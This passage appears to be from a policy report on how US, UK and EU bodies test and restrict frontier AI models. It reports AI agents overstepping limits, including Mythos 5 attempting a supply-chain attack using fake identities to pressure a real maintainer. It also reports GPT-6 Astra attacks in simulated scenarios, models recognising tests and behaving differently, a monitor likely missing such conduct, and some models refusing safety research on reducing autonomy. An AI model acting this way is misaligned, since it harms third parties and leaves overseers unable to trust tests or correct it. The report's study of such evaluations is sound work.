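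These tests would have done little to help the government institute in the invented case, because neither joint test studied deception. If a model falsely claimed to have found a flag, the marking program would record a failure, just as it would if the model admitted it had failed. A person reading the record might notice the lie, and US AISI did ask experts to read records of o1's hacking attempts, but their task was to judge how difficult and realistic the challenges were and how capable the models were. OpenAI separately studied signs of deception in o1's written reasoning, but the joint test did not check that evidence.

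Government tests have since broadened. According to NIST, CAISI has added foreign models, including the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026. UK AISI says its assessments include cyber, chemical and biological misuse, safeguards, and a model's ability to act on its own. It has also begun to test models for misalignment.

### Two renamings

On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. It also continued to test frontier models and research alignment.

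The American change went further. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that US AISI would become CAISI and serve as industry's main federal contact for testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to look for security weaknesses and hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from rival countries, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reported that CAISI would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers.

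The evidence the institutes would look for changed, particularly in the United States. Neither government took away a power to halt models, because neither institute had one.

The American changes also showed how easily a president can redirect a body that has no statute defining its duties. The Biden administration established US AISI after the 2023 executive order. The Trump administration rescinded that order and kept the institute, but changed its purpose. In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited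 a report by The Information.

According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been told informally to report to the White House. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closer contact with the president might give the centre more influence. Both could be right, because a tester who reports to the White House can tell people with the authority to act about a dangerous model, but if those people choose not to act, the public may never hear about it.

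### Britain's promised law

UK AISI has no power over developers because Parliament has never given it any. Ministers could create the institute inside a government department without a new law, since hiring scientists and inviting companies to share their models require no legal power over those companies. Forbidding a company to release a model does require legal power, and no British statute gives ministers a general power to block a release on the ground that the model is misaligned.

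Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning, it repeated the aim in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, but did not name a bill. That November, Kyle said that legislation the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

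Such a law would have prevented developers from refusing a test. It is less clear whether it would have let anyone stop a model, and ministers never published a bill that settled the question.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and that it would not appear before the next session of Parliament. AI companies and the creative industries were already in a bitter dispute over copyright, so including it made a quick agreement on testing less likely.

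The government's update on AI of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the committee cannot require the government to introduce legislation. Government bills usually take months to pass, so even a prompt change of policy was unlikely to give UK AISI new powers by December 2026.

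If the institute in the invented case were UK AISI, it could tell the developer that it still suspected deception and ask for access to the retrained model. It could also warn ministers, who could ask the company to postpone the release. The company could refuse both requests and release the model in three weeks as planned.

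## 2025 and 2026: testing a model for misalignment

UK AISI cannot stop a model, but its published alignment tests show what evidence a government would have if it wanted to stop one. In these tests, researchers put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record how often it does. They usually report a rate, such as the share of runs in which the model attacked a computer it had no permission to access.

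Capability tests can give firmer answers than tests for misalignment usually do. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. This limits how far the result applies to real companies, but the two newer models plainly have hacking skills that GPT-5.6 Sol lacks.

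### Sabotage of safety research

In its published alignment tests, UK AISI has looked mainly for sabotage of safety research and for actions that the model's operator has not authorised. Both can involve deception, because a model might hide poor work or trick someone into giving it access.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would deliberately do safety research badly. If companies come to rely on their models for this research, a model that sabotaged it could weaken the checks on itself and its successors. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

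The team used Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the user and invents the results of every command the tested model runs. Each scenario combined a research goal with a kind of task. The team also varied whether the tested model worked alone or with a user, and whether the research would change that model or a different one. Some goals were likely to provoke a reaction, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, and others were ordinary, such as improving its mathematics.

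The team found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some runs, but staff read a sample of these and judged every run in the sample a false alarm. The Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research that would reduce models' autonomy. A developer may not want such refusals, but they are much less dangerous than sabotage because the researchers know the work has not been done.

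Souly and colleagues acknowledged that they might miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was highly confident of escaping detection. They could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they were less likely to spot a hidden motive in GPT-5.

### The incident of July 2026

The clearest evidence of unauthorised action came from a test that UK AISI had designed to measure hacking skill. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in that test targeted real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

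In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute has found no evidence that the agents caused real harm.

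Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it found deception was one way to complete its assigned task. The test's design also contributed, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. A company fighting an order to withdraw its model could argue that nobody had clearly forbidden the behaviour. That argument would not explain every case, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

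Another possible defence is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. It had described the maintainer as a simulated character, and may have believed this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so that it can continue without the full record. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue from the edited summary in a simulation with no internet access.

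With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When researchers separately gave it the same information and asked about the attack, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues called this "motivated reasoning" because every argument they classed as invalid supported continuing with the task.

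These experiments are better evidence of misalignment than the original incident, because the team changed what the model knew and observed whether its behaviour changed. Järviniemi and colleagues did not establish the cause. They suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks even when its reasoning was wrong, but they lacked the training information needed to check this.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

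UK AISI next built a test for this kind of attack and used it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios with a model's help. In each scenario, the tested model had to solve a hard hacking challenge on a specified network, where earlier attempts had failed and the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Nothing in the instructions suggested attacking an outside software project. The team ran each scenario five times with the cyber classifiers off. Petri simulated the whole environment, so no attack could reach a real target.

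According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never completed one, but it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished its attempt, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

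The team then studied the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks in early testing. In 82% of these runs, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. The two older models never asked for permission. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

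The effect of that sentence supports two arguments. OpenAI could say that most of the behaviour came from unclear instructions, which a customer can easily correct. An official could reply that the model still broke an explicit rule in about 8% of runs, in a setting where it could cause serious harm. The official would also have to address OpenAI's own tests, which ranked the models the other way round. OpenAI said Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, because UK AISI tested one kind of misbehaviour and OpenAI's conclusion covered several. Lawmakers, or the authority applying the law, would have to decide whether a model that behaves better on average could still be too dangerous in one situation.

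### How many runs a finding needs

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, so that one result does not affect another. The probability that testers see no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need to bring that probability down to 5%, which takes

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

runs. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29.2%, 9 runs are enough. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%, testers need 47, and if a model misbehaves once in a thousand runs, they need about 3,000.

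By the same formula, if testers see nothing in *n* runs, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. That limit is about 1% after 300 clean runs and about 0.1% after 3,000.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the supply-chain test on eight models, so the calculation can be applied to real results. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the others are OpenAI's.

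| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | What the calculation gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 4 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 8 runs |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 36 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 42 runs |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | About 300 runs |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | About 900 runs |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | True rate probably below 1% |
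| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | True rate probably below 0.6% |

The rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are close to those in the September test, which suggests the measurement is fairly stable. Opus 4.8 reached the length limit on its record in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher.

The calculation is too optimistic for this test because the runs were not independent. The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 were 100 scenarios repeated three times each, and a scenario that leads a model to misbehave once may well do so again. If all three runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 100 independent results, and the upper limit for Opus 5.5 would be about 3%. The real limit should lie between 1% and 3%. Even with only 100 independent results for each model, the gap of 23 percentage points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the September test would be more than four times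 its standard error, far more than chance would normally produce.

The July incident gives much weaker statistics. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in one of 35 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, about nine each on average, but a model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate as high as 28%. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them. UK AISI said it could not tell how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

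Rare behaviour is also expensive to look for when each run is long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and testers with only three weeks would need to keep more than 90 going at once. Testers can save some effort by concentrating on uncertain results. UK AISI has released a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough, but no tool can reduce the number of runs needed to show that a fault is very rare.

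A rate also depends on the scenarios the testers chose. Researchers wrote situations likely to provoke an attack, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra misbehaves for ordinary customers. Most customers never give a model a hacking challenge it cannot solve. A low rate can still matter when a model does many tasks, because a fault that occurs once in a thousand tasks would occur about 1,000 times in a million similar ones.

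### Whether a model behaves in tests as it does in use

These calculations all assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If it recognises a test and acts differently, more runs will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested.

A model that recognizes a test can distort the result in either direction. It may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody will get hurt, in which case the test will exaggerate the danger. It may also behave unusually well because it thinks researchers are testing its alignment, and then the test will understate the danger. Researchers usually measure recognition by reading a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by asking it afterwards whether the situation was a test.

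In the sabotage tests, when the models could reason before answering, the Opus 4.5 preview mentioned in 17.1% of cases that it might be in a test, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The team tried to make the tests more realistic by copying the tools and message patterns of a real coding product. On ordinary tasks, even the best model could tell these simulations from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, which may be unavoidable because few real users ask a model to retrain itself.

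Astra was harder to test. In 89% of runs, it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident. Souly and colleagues thought that awareness of the simulation might have contributed to Astra's attacks, though they couldn't say how much. They still regarded the attacks as serious, partly because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence that the results were fake was also wrong. For example, it miscounted the characters in a code and concluded that the code was artificial.

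If a model says it is in a simulation, that is not reliable evidence that it would behave well outside one. OpenAI has reported such remarks in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined, which came from real work. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while claiming that the person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model says the situation is not real.

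Good behaviour is harder to interpret, particularly in Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, and it attacked in 60%. Later Anthropic models attacked far less often but recognised the test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say with confidence whether these models were better aligned or better at identifying a test. When they replayed the July incident with Opus 5.5, the model did not attack, generally because it was aware of being tested.

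Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had pointed to the same problem in September 2025. Training made models take covert actions far less often, but the trained models also recognised tests more often, and recognising a test itself made them behave better. A year later, OpenAI warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across different settings, and that readers should consider the card's results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

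Evidence from real use avoids part of this problem, but developers hold most of that evidence. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four serious incidents the company already knew about, and no others as severe. But a reviewing model can miss things. Järviniemi and colleagues say one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have failed to flag Mythos 5 during an incident at the company, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions seem legitimate.

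*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that tests before release should not be the main means of control. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in the monitored use that followed. The institute favours releasing models in stages, monitoring their behaviour and renewing their authorisation regularly. That would give officials better evidence, but it would also let some misaligned models into use before anyone knew they were misaligned.

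### A clean result after retraining

The developer in the invented case cannot tell whether retraining removed its model's deception or only taught the model to pass tests, because the model could get perfect scores on the old tests either way. Retraining may also unintentionally make the model better at recognising tests.

Developers can add to the problem by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that passes. Each new version has another chance to pass by luck or because it has adapted to that particular test, so a pass may be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

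How much officials learn when a retrained model passes depends on the test. Suppose they think it equally likely that retraining removed the deception and that it only taught the model to pass. If they repeat the old test, the model will pass in both cases, and they will learn nothing. If they use a new test that a repaired model would always pass and a faulty one would fail nine times out of ten, a pass raises the probability of a real repair from 50% to about 91%. But nobody knows the true chance that a faulty model would fail the new test. Testers can estimate it by deliberately training a fault into one model and checking whether their test detects it, but a fault that arises naturally may look different.

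Besides new scenarios, an outside institute would benefit from access to both versions of the model and a description of the retraining, so that it could check whether the new version differed only in its answers to familiar tests. OpenAI clarified in September which of its Astra tests it had built after training, which helps outsiders judge how independent the results are. Experiments like those on Mythos 5, in which researchers vary the model's information and compare its statements with its actions, could also help. They are slower than a scored test, and UK AISI published its investigation of the July incident almost three months later.

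### What the evidence could support in law

Showing that a fault is common takes far fewer test runs than showing that it is rare. Nine runs will usually expose a fault as frequent as Astra's, but ruling out one that occurs once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000. A licensing system would require the developer to show that a fault is rare, while a government defending a suspension order would only have to show that the fault exists and is serious enough to act on.

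UK AISI's evidence could most easily support a demand for more information. Even without knowing why a model attacked an outside project, an official can have good reason to ask for its written reasoning, details of its training or access to the next version. The main legal question would be whether a statute lets the authority demand these things, and in Britain UK AISI can only ask for them.

A short delay would need stronger justification, because it costs the developer money even if the model turns out to be sound. The results for Astra could provide that justification if a law allowed officials to act on a serious risk without proof of harm. They showed repeated attacks under documented conditions and a clear difference from an earlier model. The authority could defend the delay more easily if it said what would end it, such as a set number of runs on new scenarios. Otherwise the developer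 could argue that it was being held to a standard no model could meet.

A ban would be much harder to defend. The authority would have to connect behaviour in a simulation to harm in actual use and explain why milder measures would not work. OpenAI could answer that UK AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block these attacks, and that one clear sentence had eliminated most of the attacks. A court might then prefer an order requiring the classifiers, close monitoring or a smaller group of users. OpenAI's arguments would be much weaker if it planned to publish the model's weights.

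The findings on Mythos 5 would make a stronger case because UK AISI had evidence from the live internet, controlled experiments and 500 simulated runs. But the model was attempting hacking challenges without its usual safeguards, so the findings might more readily justify a ban on that use, or on running the model without supervision, than a ban on the whole model.

In the invented case, the institute's old results could justify asking for the retrained model and, if the law allowed it, delaying release until the institute had tested it. Suppose the original model had deceived its supervisors in 5% of runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing the deception at least once in the new version, the institute would need 59 independent runs if retraining had not changed that rate, and about 600 if retraining had cut it to 0.5%. That many short tests might fit into three weeks. If they showed no deception,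 the institute would have little basis for a longer delay, though it could not rule out that the model had recognised the tests.

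## August 2024 to December 2026: the European Union's power to restrict a model

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law that lets officials demand access to a frontier model and tell its developer to withdraw it. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers do not need approval before release, so the Commission's power resembles the power to issue a suspension order.

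### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines this as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society counts, so the Commission does not have to wait until someone is hurt.

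Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that developers must notify when they know they are developing such a model. Companies plan the computing power for a large training run in advance, so they usually know before the run ends that it will reach the threshold. Officials can therefore learn of a frontier model months before its release, but the notification concerns its size and capabilities and need not describe how it behaves.

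A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its capabilities, number of users and access to tools, according to its guidance. The Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

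### What developers must do

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents without undue delay; and to protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattacks. It does not set a level of risk at which developers must stop, or require them to submit a model to a government for testing before release.

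The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, adds much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

The Code's safety and security chapter, the one most relevant to misalignment, requires its signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible sources. When enforcement began, the Commission also listed loss of control as a risk that developers must address, according to Help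 Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An EU official can therefore treat evidence of misalignment as part of the job more easily than a CAISI official can.

The Code also requires signatories to set risk levels in advance and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures that can include keeping the model off the market. The company sets the levels and decides whether its model has crossed them, so a company that is too confident in its model's safety can follow the procedure and still release the model.

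By the time a new model goes on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining its risk assessment and why it decided to go ahead. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore first see the evidence on the day of release, or three weeks after it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

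Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list of signatories when the Commission first published it in August 2025. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

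### From a first suspicion to a withdrawal

The Act sets out a series of steps the Commission can take against a model. The AI Office does most of this work for the Commission.

| Step | Who decides | What it requires | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A panel of independent scientists | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | No fixed time |
| Information request (Article 91) | Commission | A need to check whether the developer complies | Deadline set in the request |
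| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Deadline for access set in the request; none for finishing |
| Request to reduce a risk (Article 93) | Commission | An evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" | Normally at least 10 working days for the developer to respond |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | Commission | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | Normally at least 10 working days for the developer to respond |
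| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | An intentional or negligent breach | No fixed time; the developer can first answer preliminary findings |

A case can begin with an alert from the scientific panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can act without one. Engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge can report evidence anonymously through an AI Office tool (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Businesses that build products on another company's model can file formal complaints about the model's developer.

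An information request can cover the documents that the Act requires and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. That could include the results of alignment tests that the developer ran before retraining its model, which an outsider would otherwise have no right to see. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to provide, and a deadline.

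If documents are not enough, or there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The developer must provide access, which can include source code. Draft rules that the Commission consulted on in March 2026 also covered access to model weights and the computers that run the model, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The final regulation took effect on 10 August and sets out how developers must give access and how the Commission selects experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. UK AISI had no right to such access when it investigated Mythos 5.

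*Article 93* then lets the Commission request three kinds of measure. The first makes a developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To deal with misalignment, the Commission would therefore use the second kind, which reduces a risk, or the third, which restricts a model's availability, withdraws it or recalls it.

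The second kind requires an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The text sets no separate condition for the third, so the Commission might claim it could withdraw a model without evaluating it first. That argument would be risky because EU measures must be proportionate, and a court would be unlikely to accept weaker evidence for a withdrawal than for a milder remedy. In a misalignment case, the Commission would probably need its own evaluation before using either kind.

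A negotiated result is more likely than a withdrawal. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access or measures. If the developer offers, during the dialogue on measures, to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often change their conduct to end an investigation. A developer whose model had deceived its testers might agree to new outside tests and a staged release, which the Commission would get faster than it could win a contested case.

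Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. The Commission must explain its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Commission could therefore legally order a halt within a day or two if officials already have the evidence and can show that the case is urgent.

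The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how long an ordinary case takes. Its rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission first fined X in December 2025, for €120 million.

### Tests and internal use before release

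The Act is weakest before a model's release, which is when the developer in the invented case found its model's deception. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had broken into outside systems during tests. Lawyers have argued that the exclusion puts those tests outside the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

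Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also say that the rules do not apply to testing and development. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU market. Both positions appear in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

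The text gives the Commission some support. Article 52 requires developers to notify it of models still in training, and Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale. Article 2's exclusion for testing before release also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is doubtful whether an agent's escape onto the internet turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. The Commission's position is strongest when the model is already on sale, because the exclusion applies to testing "prior to" release, which does not describe a test on a model that Europeans can already use. The critics have the stronger argument when nobody outside the company has used the model, but no court has ruled on the question.

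A recital, one of the explanatory passages that help courts interpret the Act, exempts models that a company uses only for its own processes. The exemption applies if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A company that used an unreleased model to tidy its internal notes would probably qualify, but probably not if it used the model to run the service it sells or to read customers' messages. gdpr.blog.hu (2024) quotes a related passage that excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies cannot assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act.

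Even on the Commission's reading, EU law is difficult to apply to a model that its developer has no plans to offer in the EU. A company could train the model in California and use it there to build the next one, without offering either in the EU.

Developers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and PPC Land gives the same date for enforcement against them. A company that keeps building on an old pre-training run could argue that its latest version also has until 2027, because the Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same company as part of the same model's life.

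### How far a request binds

The Act calls the measures in Article 93 requests, but under Article 101 a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit to those refusals too, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* also gives 3%.

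Fines are the only sanction in the rules on models. Article 101 does not include daily penalties like those in the Digital Services Act, which accumulate until a company obeys, and the Commission cannot switch off a developer's servers. A rich company could decide to pay one fine and keep its best model on sale, though it would then face a second case and the anger of European customers and governments.

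The AI Office may have more direct means of stopping a product built on the model, such as a chatbot. Amendments in July 2026 gave it sole authority over most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model and strengthened its investigative powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Mondaq reports that it can inspect premises and interview people for these systems. It also acts as a product safety authority, and under EU product law such authorities can ban a dangerous product and, as a last resort, order restrictions on access to a website. Because these powers apply to systems, they would not help against a model that has no product yet.

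A developer could ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a request. Nobody has tested whether the court would hear such a case before the Commission had imposed a fine. It probably would, because ignoring the request exposes the developer to a penalty. A challenge does not automatically suspend the request. To get a suspension, the developer would have to persuade the court that it had a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious harm that money could not repair.

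The court has full power over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. It reviews other decisions more narrowly, checking the procedure, the law, the accuracy of the facts and whether the Commission made an obvious error in judging them. In a case about deception, the judges would ask whether the Commission's tests were reliable and whether the results supported the measure it chose, but they would not run their own tests. The Commission would have to explain, for example, how it had dealt with evaluation awareness. Appeals on points of law go to the Court of Justice.

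### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

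Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the EU's rules on AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request. According to Mondaq, however, requests to model developers under Article 91 are binding, and a company can be fined for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer. One group of requests covered copyright and training data. The other covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, so the Commission was asking about safety from the start.

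On 11 September, after further reports of OpenAI's agents acting outside their limits, Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases". The Commission did not threaten to act against any particular model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

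By then the EU had some access to the newest American models. In May OpenAI had offered access, but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. American export controls then delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos for months, and also cut off European users in June, The New Indian Express reports. By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. People outside the companies were already using both models, so this was not pre-release testing, and ENISA may not look for deception because it specialises in hacking. An EU official acknowledged that access could be delayed again. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

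According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October on models escaping control, the monitoring of models and the use of AI to improve AI. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

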